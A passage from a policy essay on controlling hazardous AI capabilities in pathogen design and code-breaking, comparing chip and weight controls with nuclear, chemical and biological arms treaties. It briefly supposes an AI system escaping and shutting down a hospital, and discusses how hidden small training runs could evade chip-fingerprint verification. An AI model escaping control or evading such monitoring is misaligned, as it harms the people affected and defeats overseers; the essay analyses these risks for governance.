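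This rule has problems too. Someone must decide how good a model's predictions have to be before it needs a licence, but Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to the ability to cause harm. Vaccine researchers may need the same predictions, so they would need a way to get access. A strong language model might also meet the definition by reasoning from papers it looks up. The pathogen rule therefore needs a good test and sensible exemptions, while the code-breaking rule still cannot describe the skill without also describing mathematics.

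### A test of separability

A developer could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with cryptography in its training data and one without. Both would get the same computing budget and be free to read published papers as they worked. Researchers would then set them two kinds of new problem: weakened ciphers with no published attack, and difficult mathematics unrelated to codes. For each kind, they would calculate

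share of skill removed = (full model's score − filtered model's score) ÷ (full model's score − score from guessing)

A narrow rule on models would be realistic if filtering removed 90% of the code-breaking skill and only 2% of the mathematical skill. If filtering removed only 10% of the code-breaking skill, or a large part of both skills, governments would have to choose between controlling general-purpose models and controlling what people do with them.

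The models would have to be strong enough to break some of the weakened ciphers, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that gets half of a multiple-choice test right is a poor substitute for one that can. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes to see whether better reasoning makes up for the missing data. In biology, they would first need a test whose scores predict laboratory results, and they could start developing one using viruses that infect only bacteria.

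## Whether AI has an input that can be controlled like fissile material

A government that cannot define a dangerous skill in law might instead control something that every model with the skill needs. Nuclear governance relies on controlling an input of this kind. A bomb requires particular isotopes of uranium or plutonium, and very little of either occurs naturally in usable form. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Plutonium for weapons is normally separated from uranium that has been inside a reactor, a process called reprocessing.

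A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5–5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is usually at least 90%. Enrichment is difficult and expensive because uranium's isotopes are almost identical chemically and physically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons.

Inspectors also know roughly how much material matters. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the agency uses these amounts to set its inspection goals. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to a table reprinted by the NRC, the US nuclear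 regulator. For natural uranium, it is 10 tonnes.

Some critics think the limits are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the limits for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current size. Inspectors could still weigh the resulting amounts, roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235.

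Fissile material is therefore scarce, costly to make, detectable and needed in a known minimum amount. No input to AI has all four properties.

| Input | Scarce? | Costly to make? | Detectable? | Known minimum amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its isotopes and radiation | Yes, kilograms |
| Advanced chips | Yes, few companies can make them | Yes | Large clusters are, small ones much less so | No, and the number needed falls as algorithms improve |
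| Model weights | Only until someone copies them | Costly to train, almost free to copy | Hardly | One copy is enough |
| Training data | Some laboratory data is, mathematics is not | Laboratory data is | Hardly, once public | Unknown |
| Specialist staff | Yes, in some fields | Years of training | Their employment is, their knowledge is not | No, and AI may reduce it |
| Synthetic DNA | No, though specialist suppliers make most of it | No | Yes, when someone orders it | A tiny sample, which a laboratory can copy |

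Controls on synthetic DNA and new laboratory data can help with pathogens, but neither applies to code-breaking.

Governments can vet specialists and limit whom they work for, as they do with weapons scientists. AI weakens this control by doing some of the specialists' work. The person who supervised the attack on HAWK was not a lattice expert, so a government monitoring only such experts would have missed the project.

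### Chips and the size of a narrow model

Chips are the closest match to fissile material. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the resemblance goes beyond scarcity, because computing power determines a model's capability much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They also think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. To make smuggled chips less useful, they suggest designing chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster.

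Unlike uranium, a chip is useful to someone who never possesses it. A company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, tried to restrict this kind of access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

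The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by spreading its work across several sites. If a foreign data centre refuses to provide enough information to check compliance, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a violation.

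WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low and questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill that would extend BIS's powers to remote access.

A limit that is low for a chatbot may still be high for a biological AI model. A common estimate of the work needed to train a model is

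operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Evo 2, the genome model used to design phages, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides. At roughly six operations per parameter per nucleotide, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies rarely publish the equivalent figure for their leading general-purpose models, but in January 2025 the US government set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, at which exporting a model's weights might require a licence. It expected the most advanced models to reach that level soon.

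Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | about 12 weeks |
| A model at the 2025 threshold | 10²⁶ | about 10½ years |

A customer could therefore train a model as large as Evo 2 in three months without exceeding the new limit. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $3 million. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous biological model needs, and Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect people. But controls designed for the largest general-purpose models could miss a specialised one. A cluster of 750 chips also draws only about a megawatt, so it would be much harder to spot by satellite than the data centres Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

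Governments can set a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies that obey the law can report at that level, but enforcing the requirement by tracking chips would be much harder, because on the same assumptions a single server with eight H100s would reach 10²³ operations in about a year.

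The November rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, regardless of what it is training. The rule may slow Chinese AI companies, but it would not stop the kind of buyer Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop, a terrorist group using a front company in a country outside the embargo.

Even imperfect chip controls can make a large training run harder to hide. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rivals will cooperate on such controls, as the United States and Russia did on nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States helped Russia secure the material because neither country wanted terrorists to get the uranium.

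### Theft and open release

A model's weights are the product of the computing used to train it, and their owner may not notice if someone copies them. They are also hard to lock away, because a company has to load them onto its chips to serve customers, and some employees need access for their work.

In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, to make thieves afraid to use them. The announcement could be a bluff. This might deter a government that wants to use a stolen model for sensitive work, but a terrorist with no systems worth attacking has less to fear.

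Companies also give weights away. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. That month, US government evaluators judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In July they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports both evaluations.

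These figures describe general performance, and the gap between open and closed models may be different on a single skill. Fluri and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, an open model, broke 32 of the 49 schemes in CryptanalysisBench with known practical attacks, while Mythos 5, the best closed model, broke 42. Both models came out in June 2026, so the open model broke about three-quarters as many of these schemes with no delay. The gap may be wider on schemes with no published attack.

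Some specialised biological models have no lag between closed and open release. Evo 2 is open-weight, and so were most of the potentially dangerous tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite. Guarding the weights of commercial chatbots would not restrict access to these tools.

### Whether US export controls cover weights

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general export control on model weights, though it had one on paper for almost two years. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed against granting one for most destinations. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad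 with certain US-controlled chips.

Published weights were exempt, as was any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published one, so each large open release could have exempted more closed models. A developer could also train a published model further with up to 10²⁵ operations without needing a licence for the new weights. That is over four times the estimated total for Evo 2, so the rule allowed substantial unlicensed training of a published model in a hazardous speciality.

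In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury noted that it remained legally in effect. On 19 November 2026 the new chip rule, which tightened control of chips, repealed most of the earlier rule, including the category for weights, and so ended the formal control of weights.

The government can still act against a particular company. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that claiming jurisdiction over a model itself and treating access to it as an export are both new. Because the letter was private, other companies may be under similar orders without outsiders knowing. A letter to an American company also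 doesn't restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even perfect security for existing weights would not stop someone from training an equivalent model later. Better algorithms need less computing power for the same result, and each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from $100 million to $1 million is

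*t* = ln(100) ÷ ln(*r*)

| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach $1 million | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | $12.5 million |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | $3.7 million |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | $460,000 |

Only governments and large companies could afford the capability at $100 million, but if the cost fell to $1 million, a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could afford it too. By contrast, the kilograms of fissile material needed for a bomb don't shrink by a factor of 100 in a few years.

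Estimates of how quickly AI's computing requirements fall are very uncertain. In 2024, Epoch and academic colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months, a fall of slightly less than threefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the cost of the computing would fall a hundredfold in 2.8 to 7.8 years if nothing else changed, and sooner if chips became cheaper.

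The estimate came from tests of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted ordinary text, so it may be wrong for a hazardous skill in the late 2020s. The computing power needed for a biological skill might fall more slowly if the obstacle is a shortage of laboratory data. It might also fall suddenly if someone finds that a little extra training on a public model is enough to produce the skill.

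The cost of training from scratch matters only if attackers have no easier way to get the capability. A capability that costs $100 million to build could reach them four months later if another company published a model with it. A four-year delay would therefore require every company able to build such a model to have good security and to withhold the model's weights.

### How much delay would be enough

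Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. On this view, controls can be worthwhile even if they do not fully prevent proliferation.

In the earlier example of misuse, which used invented numbers, 100,000 people able to carry out an attack produced an average of one a year, and 10,000 produced one every ten years. If leaky controls kept the number at 10,000 for 4.2 years, they would cut the chance of at least one attack in that time from over 98% to about 34%. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk of a catastrophe would still be high.

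Whether a delay is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. The US policy on DNA screening, issued in November 2026, does not take full effect until October 2027. If a closed model had shown a new and dangerous biological skill when the policy was issued, open models would have had the same skill four to eight months later, between March and July, before the screening rules fully applied. Cryptography needs much longer because, as Fluri and colleagues point out, cryptographic standards are built into hardware and other systems that take years to replace. A browser maker, which can send users a fix over the internet, might need only weeks.

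Supporters of nonproliferation could test whether delay gives defenders enough time by running each new open-weight model through the hazard tests already given to the best closed models. They could record when an open model first matched a closed one on a given skill, and check whether the relevant defence was ready by then. If screening, repairs or replacement codes were regularly ready first, the delay would be long enough for that hazard, even though the capability eventually spread.

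They would also need evidence that controls were causing the delay, since open models might trail closed ones anyway for lack of money or talent. The November chip rule offers a rough test. If it works, Chinese open-weight models should be further behind in 2027 than in 2026. If they stay four to eight months behind, the rule will have given defenders little or no extra time, unless the gap would have closed without it.

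## What treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons required in order to work

The November chip rule binds only the people and companies that the United States can reach. To limit a dangerous AI capability everywhere, governments would have to agree, as they have tried to do about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their four main attempts were the Baruch Plan of 1946, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention.

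### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. That March a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the experts did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's fissile raw materials and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

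Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a tougher version in June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

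The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. Countries would first destroy all their atomic weapons, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own law. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

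Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little need to compromise. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

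Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the outcome, although they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength. A country with the best AI models would face a similar problem if it asked its rivals to reveal their work first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

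### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons in return for promises on disarmament and peaceful technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. FIIA notes that the treaty took effect about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons appeared.

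Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined in 1991, after which inspectors checked its records of the uranium it had produced.

The inspections at first focused on material that governments had declared, which left a serious gap. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them at a site inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples.

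Detecting a treaty violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, within months of the first inspections in North Korea, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its samples did not match the country's account of the plutonium it had made. But other governments could not agree on a response that stopped the nuclear programme.

FIIA attributes the treaty's success partly to stigma, the shame attached to governments that consider building a bomb. A government that wanted nuclear weapons also had to spend years on visible construction, which gave other governments time to pressure it. Stigma may matter less for AI, which FIIA expects to be much easier to copy.

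### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical industry resembles the AI industry more than nuclear power does, because private companies run it and many of its products have both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans every toxic chemical unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that suits that purpose. The ban therefore covers molecules that nobody has made yet, and it would apply to anyone who tried to turn a molecule from the toxic-molecule test into a weapon.

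Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare certain plants. The requirements depend on how useful a chemical is for weapons and for ordinary industry.

| Group | Example | Peaceful use | What countries declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Mainly research on protection | Nearly all production, and no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total |
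| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants that make, process or use more than 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a weapon in the First World War | Plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Most of the industry | In general, plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check these declarations on site. Before the Covid-19 pandemic it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000. An average plant might therefore wait 20 years for a visit, although those handling the most dangerous chemicals are inspected more often. Companies had a reason to cooperate, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it.

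By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But some had not declared everything. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and its government used sarin again in 2017. That same year, Russia announced that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. In 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The convention's general ban already covered Novichok agents, but members did not add them to its Schedule 1 list until 2019, after the attack.

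The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the first 25 years. Governments may have worried that an inspection would find nothing or prompt a similar demand in return.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons, and cheap biological weapons might have helped weaker countries threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty does not mention research, so designing a pathogen on a computer might be neither clearly banned nor clearly allowed unless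 there were evidence that someone intended to make a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

Inspectors could not account for biological material the way they account for uranium, because microbes multiply. If a bacterium divided every half hour and nothing limited its growth, one cell would become 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, in a day. At a trillionth of a gram each, they would weigh about 280 grams. A government can therefore destroy its stockpile before an inspection and grow another from a sample too small to find.

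The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave other governments no right to inspect the plant. They learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

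Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting old American weapons facilities in 1991. Regular visits might therefore have removed one Soviet argument for continuing the programme, though they might also have taught each side about the other's methods.

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets and work on biological defence without catching cheats. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a similar conflict in 1946 between openness and security.

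Inspections for biological weapons can succeed if inspectors have enough power. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. But Iraq had accepted the inspections after losing a war, and no great power would accept them on the same terms.

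### Applying the conditions to pathogens and codes

These cases suggest four conditions that make a treaty easier to enforce.

| Condition | In the weapons treaties | Pathogen design | Cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Few countries could enrich uranium | Many laboratories and open models, but fewer DNA suppliers | Few organisations lead, but open models are not far behind |
| Visible facilities | Reactors and large chemical plants were hard to hide | Small laboratories look ordinary | Ordinary data centres are enough |
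| Low military value to the great powers | True of chemical and biological weapons for most of them, and the NPT let five countries keep nuclear weapons | Probably low, because an epidemic can reach the attacker's own people | High |
| Shared fear | The superpowers both feared further nuclear spread | Strong | Mixed, because countries rely on codes and also want to break them |

Pathogen design is in much the same position as biological weapons in 1972. Governments have good reasons not to want such weapons, but they would struggle to tell whether another government was making them. The Soviet programme showed that one great power can value a weapon that others consider useless. AI could make biological weapons more useful, for example by helping a government develop a pathogen together with a vaccine for its own troops.

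The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for improving the control of biological weapons, because it bans a purpose and provides for checks on the industry that supplies the means. For biology, this would mean international checks on DNA suppliers and the most hazardous data. Inspectors could use records from the controls described earlier to look for unusual orders, as they did in Iraq. Small laboratories that avoided those suppliers would still be hard to find.

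Cryptanalysis differs because governments have never renounced it. Agencies such as the NSA try to break foreign codes every day, and no general treaty forbids peacetime spying. FIIA suggests one power could reduce tension by taking a voluntary step and persistently encouraging others to follow. Nixon did something similar with biological weapons, and he could show it by turning part of the US weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick over to cancer research. A country that gave up codebreaking would lose intelligence and have no comparable way to prove that it had stopped.

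Verification would also destroy what the agency was trying to protect. An inspector who learned that an agency could break a particular cipher could warn its users to replace it, so a secret attack may lose nearly all of its value as soon as the other side knows about it. Inspection does less damage to missiles, which keep most of their military value after an inspector counts them.

A treaty on cryptanalysis would therefore have to resemble the NPT more than the Biological Weapons Convention. It would let countries with advanced code-breaking keep it while they cooperate to stop criminals and other groups from getting it. These countries could help others replace weak codes, much as nuclear powers offer peaceful nuclear technology. But without a controllable input like fissile material, they would have few ways to stop someone else from discovering the same methods.

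States might do better with a rule about particular uses. Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, used an attack on the MD5 hash function to appear to be genuine Microsoft software. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. Investigators could study the forged certificate because it was on infected computers, whereas reading a copied message leaves no such evidence. A promise not to forge signatures on civilian software updates would therefore be partly checkable, although identifying the culprit could still be difficult.

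### Verifying an AI agreement

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concern large training runs. One detailed scheme, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, works roughly as follows:

1. Governments keep track of who owns advanced AI chips.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
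4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the declared models.
5. They repeat small parts of the training to check that the developer's record is genuine.

The scheme works much better for large models than for small ones. Suppose that a declared data centre has *N* chips, a hidden training run uses *k* of them, and inspectors examine *n*. If every chip in the hidden run holds an incriminating fingerprint, the chance of missing them all is about

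(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 400 to have a 95% chance of detecting a training run that used 750 of them. To have the same chance of detecting a run on a single eight-chip server, they would need to examine about 31,000. By the earlier estimate, such a server could train a fairly substantial biological AI model in a year, and its owner could put it in an undeclared building rather than in the data centre.

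Checking training would also miss most work on cryptography. The attack on HAWK used an existing model, so the fingerprints would have looked normal. Inspectors would have to read records of what the model did, and those records would contain the attack.

Company audits could provide some of the information for an international system. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies in the voluntary White House accord agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. But a rival government has little reason to trust an auditor that an American company hires and pays.

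AI could also help enforce older treaties. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work, and no such system is publicly known to be in use.

Such a system could search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs like Iraq's nutrient imports. It would save inspectors time, but somebody would still have to visit suspicious sites, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. Other countries might also distrust a system built in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a Soviet physicist who predicted in 1946 that any international organisation controlling atomic energy would "in reality, probably" be American.

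### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

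An incident channel requires less trust than an inspection, because each government decides what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the US and China would still first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to warn each other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the warnings. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

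On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be difficult for hazardous skills, because a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen may contain dangerous information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews research that found a similar problem in nuclear safety cooperation, where sharing the more complex safety technologies took a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not include who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

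Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

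The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance.

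At the same summit, China, Russia and the United States issued a written declaration committing them to talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. On AI, the United States was tightening controls on China while asking for its cooperation. The rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it.

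Two governments could agree fairly easily to report an AI system that escaped and shut down a hospital, since both would want the warning. Agreeing to report an AI system that had broken a cipher both countries used would be much harder. The side that made the discovery could warn the other and protect everyone's data, or it could stay silent and read the other's messages.

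## Whether governments can keep code-breaking discoveries secret

A government that learns of a new attack on a widely used cipher also has to decide what to tell its own public. It can publish the attack, warn people without explaining why, or ask the discoverers to keep quiet. The United States has tried to keep both nuclear weapon designs and cryptography secret. For decades it put cryptography on the same export control list as tanks and missiles. That history gives a rough idea of how long such secrets last.

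### Nuclear designs that are secret from birth

Most US government secrets begin when an official classifies information the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act instead treats all data about designing and making nuclear weapons, or producing the material for them, as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document.

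The best-known court case began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In March a federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war.

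The secret lasted another six months. During the case, a researcher for the magazine's side found hydrogen bomb reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in November. No appeal court ruled on whether the government may keep a private person's own idea secret.

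American physicists found the two-stage design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951. It stayed secret from the American public until 1979, but physicists in the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, reached the same idea in about 1954.

No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. A reader who understood the design would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and a working atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb. Someone who reads a practical attack on a cipher needs only a computer to carry it out, so a leak in cryptography could do much more harm.

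### Cryptography as a munition

The US government relied on export law to control cryptography. That law treated encryption as a munition and could treat publishing a technical paper about it as an export. Congress never made cryptography "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that cryptographers who presented their work at its conferences might be breaking the arms-export rules. He wrote as a private citizen and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said the letter was his own idea, and a Senate committee later accepted this. The letter still led researchers at MIT to delay mailing copies of their paper on RSA to people who had asked for it. It also led Martin Hellman of Stanford to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October,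 because the university's lawyer thought Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student.

In 1978 the government used another law, which lets it keep patent applications secret, to forbid the computer scientist George Davida from discussing an encryption device he had invented. It withdrew the order within months after protests. The NSA and academics then looked for a compromise, and in 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

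A government request for secrecy can fail even when a company agrees to it. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox complied, but copies had already gone to outside reviewers. The activist John Gilmore obtained one and posted it on the internet.

The export rules had more effect on products. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken it for foreign customers. The rules covered software on disks but not in printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer. The weakened versions outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using leftover export-grade keys, which by then cost about $100 to break.

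In 1992, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. A federal judge agreed in April 1996, and in December she ruled that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. That same month, the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list but still required licences. An appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. The case therefore gives publishers of code a strong argument but no binding appeals court ruling.

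These controls mostly restricted tools for protecting information, whereas the discoveries of 2026 are ways to defeat those tools. Restricting code-breaking methods is easier to justify because fewer people need them, but the legal obstacles are similar. US export rules generally exempt published research, and President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produced or controls. A company's own discovery does not obviously qualify. If a small company team worked closely with the NSA, officials could more easily argue that the government controlled its results.

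### How long cryptographic secrets lasted

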